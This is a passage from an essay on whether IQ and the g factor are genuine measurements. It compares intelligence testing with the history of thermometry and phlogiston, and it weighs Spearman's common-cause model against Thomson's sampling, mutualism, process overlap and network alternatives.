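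In Uher's view, psychometric scores meet neither condition. They have no unit, so psychologists give them meaning by comparing people within a sample. Psychologists also choose questions that separate people consistently and predict outcomes they care about. A statistical model processes numbers the same way whatever they stand for. Uher therefore calls scores pragmatic quantifications and compares them with the price of the apples. A price is useful and may predict a great deal, but unlike weight, it is not a property of the apples and can change while they stay the same.

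The comparison suits an instrumentalist, but it exaggerates the difference between IQ and weight. Buyers and sellers can change an apple's price without changing the apple, whereas a person's score depends on the answers they gave. Some subtests even begin with real measurements, such as how long someone takes to copy symbols in seconds, a unit that means the same everywhere. But those seconds measure copying speed, and Uher's objection applies when a psychologist combines that speed with other results and calls the total intelligence.

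Other critics go further than Michell. In Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, Jörg-Henrik Heine and Moritz Heene hold that psychologists cannot match mental phenomena one to one with the positive real numbers. Paul Barrett argues in the same article that genuine measurement in psychology requires meeting the axioms of quantity. Michell's more cautious position has better support, because psychologists have not run enough of the relevant tests to know whether intelligence would pass them.

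### Whether the instruments agree

People may also trust a property because different ways of measuring it agree. In *True numbers and fake numbers*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cousin_it (2014) calls mass a true number and utility, the economist's measure of how much people value things, a fake one. One sign of a true number is that independent methods give the same result. Another is that when two methods disagree, people look for the error instead of calling both results equally valid. cousin_it includes intelligence among the things for which people should try harder to find measurable components.

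In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) extracted a separate g from each of three test batteries and compared them. The 436 adults in the study, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses, had each taken all three batteries, which contained 42 tests in total. One was the 1955 Wechsler scale, which mostly asks people to answer in their own words. The other two relied more on multiple choice, one emphasizing verbal knowledge and finding rules in sequences, the other visual patterns and non-verbal reasoning. No task appeared in two batteries, although all three included a vocabulary test. The three g factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

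Some agreement was inevitable. Suppose that every test correlates with every other at ρ, and that two batteries contain k different tests each. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Even if the average correlation between tests, ρ, is only 0.3, the total scores on two different batteries of 14 tests each correlate at 0.86, and with 40 tests each they correlate at 0.94, because adding up many tests averages out what is peculiar to each.

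The finding about g factors is stronger than this because it could have come out otherwise. The statistical model estimates how g factors correlate after removing error and whatever is specific to single tests. If tests within each battery correlated at 0.30 and tests from different batteries at 0.20, the two g factors would correlate at about 0.67 (0.20/0.30). A correlation near 1 means that, apart from narrower clusters, tests from different batteries correlate about as strongly as tests from the same battery. Johnson and colleagues infer that g does not depend on which tasks a psychologist picks, but they add that g leaves out substantial abilities that the tests also measure reliably.

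A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used data from 500 Dutch seamen on five batteries with few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. Every correlation between g factors was at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest was 0.77. That test consists of four similar pattern-completion tasks, so its general factor probably reflects some skill at pattern puzzles as well as g. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013) also reports strong correlations among the general factors of six children's tests, in five samples of 83 to 200 people.

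These results are evidence against the idea that g is an accident of one publisher's choice of puzzles. By cousin_it's standard, they also make g look more like a true number than utility does. When the Culture Fair Test disagrees with the other tests, psychologists have reason to suspect it, much as a physicist would suspect a balance that disagreed with other balances.

Intelligence test batteries are much less independent of one another than weighing and pushing are as ways to measure mass. Weighing depends on gravity and pushing on inertia, and Newton needed experiments to show that the two give the same mass. On every battery, people sit and solve problems that someone else has set, and they get credit for right answers. People who are tired, anxious or unwilling to try may do worse on all of them, and people with more schooling may do better. Three spring scales from different makers,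 calibrated on Earth and taken to the Moon, would all show a mass of 10 kilograms for a 60-kilogram astronaut. Measuring the astronaut's acceleration under a known push would reveal the error, which a fourth spring scale would only repeat.

The American psychologist Linda Gottfredson, one of the best-known defenders of g, makes the same point about tests. She writes that high correlations among intelligence tests do not reveal what any of them measures "because all could be similarly mistaken". To match the agreement between measuring mass with a balance and measuring it with a push, psychologists would need a way to estimate g that does not involve solving problems. The time a person needs to see which of two lines is longer comes closer to such an estimate than another set of puzzles would, but it correlates only moderately with IQ.

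## Temperature and phlogiston as rival precedents

People measured temperature, at first badly, for about two centuries before anyone could say what it was. They also had to invent its scale, as psychologists did for IQ. This makes temperature a closer match to intelligence than mass is. In *The Structure and Measurement of Intelligence*, Eysenck (1979) points out that the concept of temperature grew out of everyday sensations of hot and cold. The concept of intelligence likewise grew out of the observation that some people learn mathematics or languages easily and others struggle.

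Because Eysenck regarded both concepts as human inventions, he thought it meaningless to ask whether IQ tests really measure intelligence. There is no separate object, like a desk, to compare the score with. He saw nothing wrong with defining temperature as what a mercury thermometer measures. Mercury was a "more or less accidental choice" from thousands of substances that expand with heat, so the definition covers thousands of other possible measurements. In his view a good IQ test also sums up a large body of facts, and we learn from theory and experiment which tests are good.

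He did add in brackets that some substances work better than others. In the 1981 passage on heat that *Differential Psychology Quote du Jour* reproduces, he used this point to defend the measurement of intelligence. He wrote that there are two theories of heat and that different ways of measuring temperature give different results, so measuring intelligence faces the same difficulties as any physical measurement. Thermometers did give different results, as Eysenck said, but physicists treated this as a problem and solved it.

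### How physicists made temperature measurable

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote a 2004 book on the history of temperature measurement, which NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes, follows chapter by chapter. Chang's account begins with the thermoscope, which had no numerical scale. In a common design, a glass bulb of air sat on top of a tube whose lower end stood in an open dish of liquid. When the air warmed, it expanded and pushed the liquid down the tube. This showed that one room was warmer than another, but not by how much.

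People trusted the thermoscope because its readings mostly matched what they felt, and then they used it to correct what they felt. After someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, a basin of lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows the same level throughout the basin.

The thermoscope's reading changed with the weather as well as with temperature, because the atmosphere pressed on the open dish. At 20°C, a 3 percent rise in pressure, which is ordinary as bad weather clears, squeezed the air in the bulb as much as a drop of about 9 degrees would have. In a 1974 article on IQ, which Akbay takes up, the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin used this example to argue that measurement has to develop together with theory. Anyone who defined temperature as whatever a thermoscope measures would have had no reason to seal the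 tube. People had to understand that air has pressure before they could see that the reading mixed two quantities.

A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman graduated thermometers by a private standard. Proposed fixed points included the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in. Melting ice and boiling water became the standard, but water does not always boil at the same temperature, even at the same air pressure. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

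Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam above the water instead, which worked much better, though partly by luck. John Aitken found around 1880 that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual temperature without condensing, so the steam point is steady only because ordinary air is dusty. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, quotes Chang's conclusion that good fixed points "must be manufactured" if they do not occur naturally.

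Eysenck's thousands of substances did not agree between the fixed points. Suppose instrument makers mark 0 and 100 on mercury, alcohol and water thermometers and divide the space between the marks evenly. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. At least two of the three liquids must expand unevenly, but finding out which ones seems to require already knowing the true temperature.

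De Luc tried to get around this in 1772 by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees centigrade should give a mixture at 50. In such a mixture, a mercury thermometer read about 48, an alcohol thermometer 42 and a water thermometer 24, so he declared mercury the best. But he had assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture would be hotter than 50 degrees, while René-Just Haüy's implied that it would be colder.

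The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried a more modest test in the 1840s. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another, even if nobody knows the true temperature. As the NYU notes show, mercury thermometers failed this test above the boiling point of water because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury thermometers made with two different kinds of glass read 354.0 and 360.5. Regnault then filled two air thermometers with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees across a range of more than 300 degrees.

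Regnault's test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two different values in the same situation. The test can rule out an instrument but cannot prove that one is right. If two types of thermometer had each been consistent but disagreed with each other, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied a definition that did not depend on any substance. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the efficiency of an ideal heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In 1854, in the second version of his scale, Thomson used this to define temperature. If an ideal engine takes in heat $Q_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and gives off heat $Q_2$ at the lower temperature $T_2$, then

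$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

For example, if the engine takes in 400 units of heat, turns 100 into work and gives off the other 300, the hotter body's temperature is 4/3 that of the colder one. If the colder body is at 300 kelvins (about 27°C), the hotter one is at 400 (about 127°C).

Nobody can build an ideal engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas, one whose molecules do not attract each other, would give the same temperatures. Thomson and James Joule therefore measured how much real gases differ from an ideal one. They forced gas through a narrow opening, which cools most real gases slightly but would not change the temperature of an ideal gas. They used the amount of cooling to calculate corrections to the air thermometer of about 0.04 degrees at 40°C and 0.4 degrees at 300°C, according to the NYU notes.

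Physicists had to measure the cooling with the same ordinary thermometers they were trying to correct. This is circular but harmless, because the errors in those thermometers were already small, and physicists could repeat the procedure with the corrected instrument and check that the next correction was smaller. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, and in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* he says that "We start from where we stand". Scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

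So Eysenck was wrong to say that heat is ultimately defined by the instruments used to measure it. Thomson's definition mentions no thermometer, which is why physicists could use it to correct all of them. The choice of a standard was also deliberate, since Regnault tested mercury and rejected it for high temperatures. De Luc and Regnault both worked on whether an instrument really measures the thing in question, which Eysenck thought was a meaningless question.

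### How test makers checked their tests

Lavelle (2023), in *Growth From Uncertainty*, applies epistemic iteration outside physics, to research on infants, where many findings have failed to replicate, and argues that the field can still advance. IQ testing began much as thermometry did. Early users of the thermoscope relied on how warm things felt, and Binet and Simon compared their results with teachers' opinions of the same children, revising the tests where the two did not match.

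Akbay argues that the testers never escaped this circularity. Henry Goddard, who translated Binet's scale for American use, distrusted it until its results matched his assistants' opinions of the children in their institution. Lewis Terman turned it into the Stanford-Binet in 1916, and three years later cited the close agreement between examiners using the same test as strong evidence of its validity. He and Maud Merrill then judged their 1937 revision by how well it agreed with the 1916 version. They also removed tasks they considered unfair to one sex, so nobody could use the finished scale to find out whether the sexes differed overall.

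Terman and Merrill saw part of the problem. They had to assume that intelligence follows a bell curve to make a scale with equal units, but they would have needed such a scale to check the assumption. They compared this to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". David Wechsler, whose tests later overtook theirs, asked how school progress could validate a test that Binet had designed to avoid relying on teachers, but then used the same sort of evidence for his own.

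Akbay calls this history degenerate bootstrapping. He thinks every young science needs bootstrapping, but that it is degenerate when definitions, tests and theories are only ever adjusted to fit one another. In his view the testers had no independent anchor, because school marks come from examinations that resemble the tests, and success at work depends heavily on school marks.

In one of his examples of this circle, Alan Kaufman designed a test around two theories of how the brain processes information, and critics objected that it did not measure the broad abilities that factor analysts had found in other tests. It is as if physicists had rejected Thomson's scale because it differed from a mercury thermometer's.

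A defender of the tests can point out that IQ scores would pass something like Regnault's test. People get similar scores a month apart, and the g factors from quite different batteries correlate almost perfectly. These are impressive results, but correlation is a much weaker check than Regnault's. Readings from mercury and water thermometers at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 degrees on the mercury scale correlate at 0.96, which would be very high for two mental tests. Yet the water thermometer reads 5 when the mercury one reads 25.

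Akbay's diagnosis is also a little too sweeping about independence. In Scotland, children's IQ scores predicted later death records, which nobody designed to resemble a test. But those records could not have served as an anchor, since an early death is no reason to revise a child's IQ score. An anchor has to be a second way of measuring the same property, good enough to show when the first is wrong.

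Physicists could check one measure of temperature against others. A mercury thermometer can't be used to find the temperature at which mercury freezes, so Claude Pouillet measured it with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which responds to temperature by producing a voltage rather than by expanding. Granados Mateo reports that the results were all near −40°C. Any one of these instruments could have been wrong, but they worked on different principles and were unlikely to share the same error.

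### Mental speed and brain scans as an anchor

Jensen hoped that speed could do this for g. In his laboratory, people pressed a button as soon as a light came on, or chose between a few simple responses, and usually took well under a second. Some tasks were so easy that he excluded anyone who made a mistake on an untimed version, so the remaining differences were in speed, not knowledge. People with higher g responded faster. The correlation between g and response time averaged about −0.35 for a single task and reached about −0.70 when he combined several.

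Jensen also reported a study in which 147 male students watched a changing pattern while electrodes recorded how long the signal took to travel from the eye to the back of the brain. Faster signals went with higher scores on an untimed reasoning test, with a correlation of 0.26, or 0.37 after correction for the narrow range of ability among students. The signal takes about a tenth of a second, which is too short for reasoning to affect it, so Jensen concluded that clever strategies could not explain the high scorers' faster signals. He also said the finding needed ample replication.

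Jensen explained the purpose of an anchor by comparing IQ tests with measuring people's height by their shadows. At one time and place, the tallest person has the longest shadow. If shadows are longer a generation later, nobody can tell without a ruler whether people are taller or the sun is lower. Test scores also depend on what people have learned, and Jensen remarked that Plato could have answered at most three of the general knowledge questions on the Wechsler test. He proposed tying test scores to reaction times and measurements of the brain, which don't depend on learning in this way.

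Rex Jung and Richard Haier's parieto-frontal integration theory (2007) attributes differences in g to a network of 14 areas, mostly in the parietal lobes (towards the top and back of the brain) and the frontal lobes. In their account, areas at the back and sides process what a person sees and hears, parietal and temporal areas combine this information into a more abstract form, and frontal areas test possible solutions and choose one. The evidence Akbay summarizes includes a correlation between IQ and the amount of grey matter in many of these areas. People with higher scores also have shorter paths between the parietal and frontal parts of the network.

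Akbay has two replies. One is that the findings conflict. In 1988 Haier found that high scorers' brains used less energy while they solved reasoning puzzles, and concluded that their brains were more efficient. Later, men who were good at mathematics showed more brain activity during mathematics problems, while women showed no clear relation between ability and activity. When tasks were hard, high scorers' brains were more active in the areas that mattered for the task. People with the same IQ can also have quite different brains.

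The flexibility goes back further. A year before Haier's study, Eysenck (1987), in *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"*, cited correlations of about 0.6 between IQ and the brain's glucose use as support for the idea that g is a kind of mental energy. Those correlations came mostly from research on dementia and ageing, where low glucose use is a sign of damage, so they do not strictly contradict Haier's result. But Eysenck took high energy use as a sign of intelligence and Haier took low use as one, so energy use is not yet much of a physical anchor for the concept.

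Akbay's other reply is that researchers judge every brain measure by how well it correlates with IQ. If nerve speed did not correlate with IQ, they would drop nerve speed and keep the IQ scores. Jensen's work partly supports this. When he and John Kranzler analysed reaction times together with ordinary tests, only about half of the variation in reaction time was related to g. Jensen interpreted the other half as mainly differences in the senses and muscles, which is plausible because subtracting the time for the simplest possible reaction raises the correlation with g. But he was still using g to decide which half counted as thinking.

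Akbay concedes part of the case, however. He thinks the parieto-frontal theory is circular only insofar as it depends on categories taken from the tests, and progressive insofar as it adds to knowledge of the brain. He expects its findings to push researchers towards a new theoretical foundation, and says it is too early to judge a theory from 2007. His assessment is fair. No one can yet use a brain scan to show that a particular person's IQ score is five points too high, whereas Joule and Thomson could correct the air thermometer by fractions of a degree.

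### Phlogiston, animal magnetism and caloric

Temperature, mass and gravity are poor evidence for the instrumentalist because scientists kept all three concepts. To judge how far usefulness can justify a concept, we also have to look at useful concepts that scientists gave up.

Phlogiston was the best known of these. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that everything combustible contained phlogiston and released it in burning. The idea explained a good deal. In their account, wood burns down to a little ash because most of it is phlogiston, which escapes, and a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold no more phlogiston. Rusting is a slow loss of phlogiston, and smelting restores it. An ore heated with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, becomes a shiny metal. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley heated a compound of lead in hydrogen, which some chemists believed to be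 phlogiston itself. The gas disappeared and metallic lead appeared, as they would have predicted.

Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining why iron gains weight when it rusts. If 100 grams of iron turns completely into the red oxide, the oxide weighs about 143 grams, although the iron has supposedly lost phlogiston. Some chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, but that did not fit the burning of wood, which leaves ash lighter than the wood. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning and rusting substances combine with a gas from the air, which he named oxygen, and within a few decades hardly any chemists still believed in phlogiston.

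Jensen thought psychologists should also abandon the word "intelligence". They had tried for nearly a century to agree on what it meant, and he thought they were no more likely to succeed than the chemists who argued about the nature of phlogiston. In his view, talking about several "intelligences", or adding adjectives such as "practical" or "social", only made the confusion worse. Psychologists could drop the word without denying the facts, just as chemists dropped phlogiston without denying that things burn. Jensen wanted psychologists to keep only g and the measurable abilities behind it.

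Jensen also compared g with animal magnetism, the force Anton Mesmer claimed to send into his patients to put them in a trance. Investigators, among them Benjamin Franklin, found no sign of it apart from the trances it was meant to explain, and the term became just another name for hypnosis. Jensen thought g was different because it correlates with things outside mental tests, such as reaction time and nerve speed.

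This is a good reason to reject animal magnetism, but phlogiston would have passed the same test, since it connected burning, rusting, smelting and breathing. Jensen's distinction between g and intelligence is also less sharp than he suggests. Chemists dropped phlogiston because they had a better explanation of burning. Jensen had no established explanation of g. He hypothesized that it depends on fast and steady nerves and on how slowly new information fades, and he called parts of this hypothesis speculative.

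The history of temperature includes a similar failure. Lavoisier, who did the most to get rid of phlogiston, believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Caloric was useful too. Laplace used it to argue that air thermometers give true temperatures, which is nearly right. Carnot based his theory of heat engines on the assumption that engines don't use up heat, just as a mill doesn't use up water, and Thomson built the first version of his temperature scale on that theory in 1848. By 1851 Joule had convinced Thomson that engines turn some of the heat into work. Physicists gave up caloric and kept temperature, but anyone in 1830 who judged concepts only by their usefulness would have kept both.

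### What a scientist could have known in advance

In the early eighteenth century, probably nothing would have shown that temperature would last as a scientific concept and phlogiston would not. Thermometer makers still used their own private standards, while phlogiston offered a single account of fire, metals and rust, so a careful observer might well have thought phlogiston the more promising of the two.

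A better sign appeared once people started correcting their mistakes. In thermometry, each correction left a smaller disagreement. Where mercury thermometers differed by more than 6 degrees, Regnault's air thermometers differed by 0.3, and Joule and Thomson's corrections were about the same size. Chemists who gave phlogiston a negative weight fixed the problem for metals but made it worse for wood. A chemist in the 1780s could have noticed this without knowing that phlogiston theory would be abandoned, though some good chemists, including Priestley, noticed it and were not persuaded.

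By this standard, the record of intelligence testing is mixed. The tests have become more consistent, and no finding has been as damaging as the weight gain of rusting metal was to phlogiston theory. But estimates of how well scores predict job performance have diverged, ranging from 0.22 to 0.62, and independent measures have not led to any corrections of the tests. Intelligence research is about 120 years old, and thermometry took roughly 250 years to get from the thermoscope to Thomson's scale, so this record does not prove that the effort has failed, though it does not yet justify citing temperature as a precedent.

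An instrumentalist may answer that predictions remain useful even after scientists abandon the concept behind them. Eysenck notes that Einstein's theory of gravity has no attractive force like Newton's, yet Newton's equations still describe falling apples and the motion of the planets almost perfectly. Charcoal still turns ore into metal, whatever chemists believe about phlogiston, and test scores at 11 would still predict examination results at 16 if psychologists stopped believing in g. This argument supports using the tests, but it applies equally to phlogiston, so it cannot show that intelligence is a sound scientific concept.

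An IQ score could also mix several real causes, none of which deserves the name "intelligence", just as the thermoscope's single reading mixed temperature with air pressure. Intelligence would then resemble neither temperature nor phlogiston. People similarly spoke of heat and temperature as one thing until Joseph Black showed in the eighteenth century that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer.

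## One common cause or a summary of many

People discovered that the thermoscope responded to both temperature and air pressure because its reading changed with the weather even in rooms that stayed equally warm. Psychologists have had no comparable evidence to show whether g is one quantity or several. The correlations among mental tests can't settle the question, because very different accounts of the mind predict the same correlations, and only some of those accounts include a general intelligence.

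### A single cause behind four tests

In Spearman's account, a person's result on a test has two sources: g, which affects every test, and a remainder that affects only that one, including luck on the day. If we express results in standard deviations above or below the average, the result on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is the remainder and $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, which equals its correlation with g. To find out how two tests correlate, multiply their equations together and average over many people. Three of the four products average zero, because the remainders have nothing to do with g or with one another. What is left is the product of the loadings:

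$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j.$$

If four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, they correlate like this:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The table passes Spearman's check, the tetrad equation, because 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. A psychologist could also work out the loadings from the table alone. For test 1, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 is 0.64, which is the square of 0.8, so g accounts for 64 percent of the variation. For test 4 it accounts for 25 percent.

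This is a common cause model, in which one hidden variable produces all the correlations. Thermometers hanging in the same rooms fit this model. Their readings rise and fall together because the temperature affects all of them, though each also has its own errors.

### Thomson's random samples

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how such a table could arise without g. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small elements, people differ in each one, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in any other. Each test draws on a random selection of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements.

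Let test 1 use 640 of the elements, test 2 use 490, test 3 use 360 and test 4 use 250. Tests 1 and 2 will then have about 1,000 × 0.64 × 0.49 ≈ 314 elements in common. The more elements two tests share, the more closely their scores go together, and the correlation is 314 divided by $\sqrt{640 \times 490} = 560$, or 0.56. In general, if the mind has $N$ elements and two tests use shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of them,

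$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i \times N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}.$$

The shares 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 are the squares of the four loadings, so Thomson's model gives the same six correlations as Spearman's, apart from chance differences of around 0.01 in a particular draw. But nothing in Thomson's model corresponds to g. Only about 28 of the 1,000 elements enter all four tests, and they account for about 4 percent of the variation in test 1, whereas g accounts for 64 percent in Spearman's model.

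In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Shalizi (2007) simulated a larger version, in which 1,000 imaginary people had 2,766 unrelated abilities and took eleven tests. Each test used between 232 and 882 of those abilities, and only three abilities entered every test. A standard factor analysis nevertheless found a single factor that accounted for 48 percent of the variation in the scores, and the usual statistical check found no evidence of more than one factor. That percentage was high by chance, but the average over a thousand new draws was 29 percent, which would still be a respectable general factor in a set of real tests.

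Shalizi does not think the mind works like this. He points out that the simulated tests fit a single factor too well. Real intelligence tests fail the check for a single factor because they form clusters, such as verbal and spatial tests. Purely random draws from one pool of abilities do not produce such clusters.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's tests correlate because they overlap. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam proposed that abilities might correlate even if the tests did not overlap at all, because the abilities help one another to develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow an argument, and a child who follows arguments learns more words. They called this model mutualism and adapted it from an equation that ecologists use for species that affect each other's numbers. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017),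 in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give it as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}.$$

The left side is the speed at which ability $i$ is growing. On the right, $x_i$ is its present level, $a_i$ sets how fast it grows, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities. The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off at $K_i$. The second term adds this help, with $M_{ij}$ as the strength of the help from ability $j$. The limits depend on a person's genes and surroundings. The mathematical proofs assume that the limits are unrelated to one another, so in them no single difference between people affects all their abilities.

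Growth stops when the right side reaches zero. Setting it to zero and simplifying gives

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j,$$

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets. Suppose that vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.2. Ruth has a limit of 10 for both, and both settle at 12.5. Omar has a limit of 14 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning. His vocabulary settles at 16.7 and his reasoning at 13.3, which is better than Ruth's, although the two have the same limit for reasoning. Among many such people, vocabulary and reasoning would correlate at about 0.38 if the limits varied equally.

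With more abilities, much weaker help is enough. If sixteen abilities help one another with a strength of 0.04, every pair correlates at about 0.26, just as sixteen tests would if each had a loading of 0.51 on a common g. Van der Maas and colleagues prove that when abilities help one another equally, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a common cause model in which every test has the same loading. They add that the positive correlations can remain even if the help is uneven and some abilities hinder others. The model would be implausible if it needed strong effects, because practice at one skill usually does little for unrelated ones.

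### A bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway keep Thomson's idea that tests overlap but specify what the tests have in common. In their process overlap theory (summarized in Kovacs and Conway, 2019), many kinds of tests draw on a group of executive processes, which keep a person's attention on the task and protect what they are holding in mind from distraction. Each test also draws on processes specific to its subject matter, such as words or shapes.

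Much of the evidence for the theory comes from comparing two kinds of memory test. In a word span test, people hear a list of words and repeat it. In a reading span test, they read several sentences and then recall the last word of each. Both require people to remember words, but in the reading span test they have to do so while doing something else. Scores on tests like reading span predict intelligence scores and school achievement better than scores on simple memory tests do. Verbal and spatial versions of these tests also correlate more strongly with each other than verbal and spatial versions of simple memory tests do.

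Strength in one element makes up for weakness in another in Thomson's model, where the elements add up, but not in process overlap theory. As a simplified example, a person might keep track of the task 60 percent of the time and know 90 percent of the words on a vocabulary test. If both are necessary for a right answer, this person gets about 54 percent of the questions right, and even a perfect vocabulary would not bring the score above 60 percent. The same ceiling applies to a test of spatial puzzles or arithmetic. For someone who keeps track 98 percent of the time, the ceiling hardly matters, and the scores depend mostly on knowledge of words, shapes or numbers.

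The theory therefore implies that tests should correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers, and they do. The theory also fits the finding that a person's worst performance on a mental task predicts g better than their best. The simple common cause model, in which a test score is a loading times g plus a remainder, predicts neither pattern. Kovacs and Conway also predicted that the difference in correlations between low and high scorers would be larger for tests like reading span than for tests like word span, and later data supported this.

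Kovacs and Conway deny that the executive processes are just g under another name, because they think there are several such processes, largely independent of one another, and that none has to take part in every test. The difference is partly one of degree, because a single process that limited performance on nearly every test would in effect be a common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues have proposed a model that combines mutual help, overlapping tests, environmental influences and a few especially central processes. They say that a central process such as working memory could correlate almost perfectly with g.

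So far it does not. *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021) reports that working memory capacity correlates at 0.6 to 0.8 with the part of g that concerns reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but only at 0.3 to 0.6 with g as a whole, which also includes reasoning with acquired knowledge.

### From a factor to a cause

Shalizi concludes from Thomson's model that factor analysis is a good way to summarize data, but that using it to find causes is like telling the time from a stopped clock. It may be noon when the clock shows twelve, but the clock is not evidence of that. Likewise, Shalizi grants that g may be a real cause, but argues that the factor is not evidence for it.

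As earlier writers had noted, a general factor must appear when all the correlations are positive, but its size can vary. Shalizi argues that even the size is less impressive than it looks. He generated a thousand tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no underlying causes. On average the best single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variation, which is within the range psychologists report for g. This comparison slightly favors his argument, because his correlations ranged from 0 to 1. When he kept them between 0 and 0.5, which is closer to real mental tests, the figure was 29 percent. A real g that accounts for 40 percent of the variation among a larger number of tests is therefore larger than arithmetic alone would produce, but the difference shows only that the tests correlate fairly strongly and doesn't explain why they do.

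Eric Turkheimer's essay for Cato Unbound makes the point with only two abilities, h and i, which have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that test A depends on h with a loading of 0.8 and on i with a loading of 0.2, and the other three have these loadings:

| | Loading on h | Loading on i |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Test B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Test C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Test D | 0.3 | 0.6 |

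The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on h plus the product of their loadings on i. A and B correlate at 0.62 and C and D at 0.54, while the correlations across the two pairs lie between 0.32 and 0.39. Every correlation is positive, although people who are good at h are no more likely than anyone else to be good at i. Turkheimer thinks g theorists confuse the sign of the correlations with the number of abilities behind them. Tests of ability have right answers, so talent of any kind tends to help and hardly ever hurts. The correlations therefore come out positive whether the tests depend on one ability or twenty.

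This example fails Spearman's check, since 0.62 × 0.54 is 0.33 and the other two products are about 0.13. Real tests fail it too, and Turkheimer takes this as proof that one dimension is not enough. Modern g theorists agree and place narrower factors between g and the tests, but they hold that those factors still correlate because of g.

Defenders of a single common cause also have a good reply to the case of two unrelated abilities, h and i. If these existed, someone ought to have devised a nearly pure test of each by now, and the two tests would hardly correlate. Jensen reported that no two mental abilities are consistently uncorrelated in a broad sample of people. The reply is much weaker against Thomson, who proposed so many elements that nobody could isolate one. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a test of a single ability.

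Jensen and Eysenck attacked Thomson's model more directly, and van der Maas and colleagues list three of their objections. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas a mind made of widely shared elements should suffer general losses.

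Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that the facts behind these objections are solid. The digit example may count in favour of process overlap theory. Repeating digits backwards takes more mental control than repeating them forwards and correlates more strongly with g, so two tests with nearly the same content can differ in exactly the processes that Kovacs and Conway consider important. The brain damage argument also raises a difficulty for the view that a single power drives all abilities, since a patient who loses one ability and keeps the rest is hard to explain on that view.

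### Evidence that could separate the models

A larger sample cannot distinguish two models that imply the same table, and looking at individual answers instead of total scores does not always help either. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) studies a network model from the physics of magnets, in which each particle points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. If right and wrong answers replace up and down, the network gives every possible pattern of answers exactly the same probability as a certain kind of model with hidden abilities does.

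Simple versions of the models do make different predictions, though. Among people with the same results on tests 1 and 2 in Spearman's table, the correlation between tests 3 and 4 falls from 0.30 to about 0.10. It does not fall to zero because matching people on two imperfect tests does not match them exactly on g, so some of the correlation that g produces always remains. In a network, if two abilities have no direct link, their correlation disappears when the other abilities are held constant. When van der Maas and colleagues compared such models on results from the third edition of the Wechsler adult test, a network with some links missing fitted better than a model with g above a set of narrower factors. This is only modest evidence for the networks, because the researchers used the same data to decide which links to remove, dropping those that were not statistically significant.

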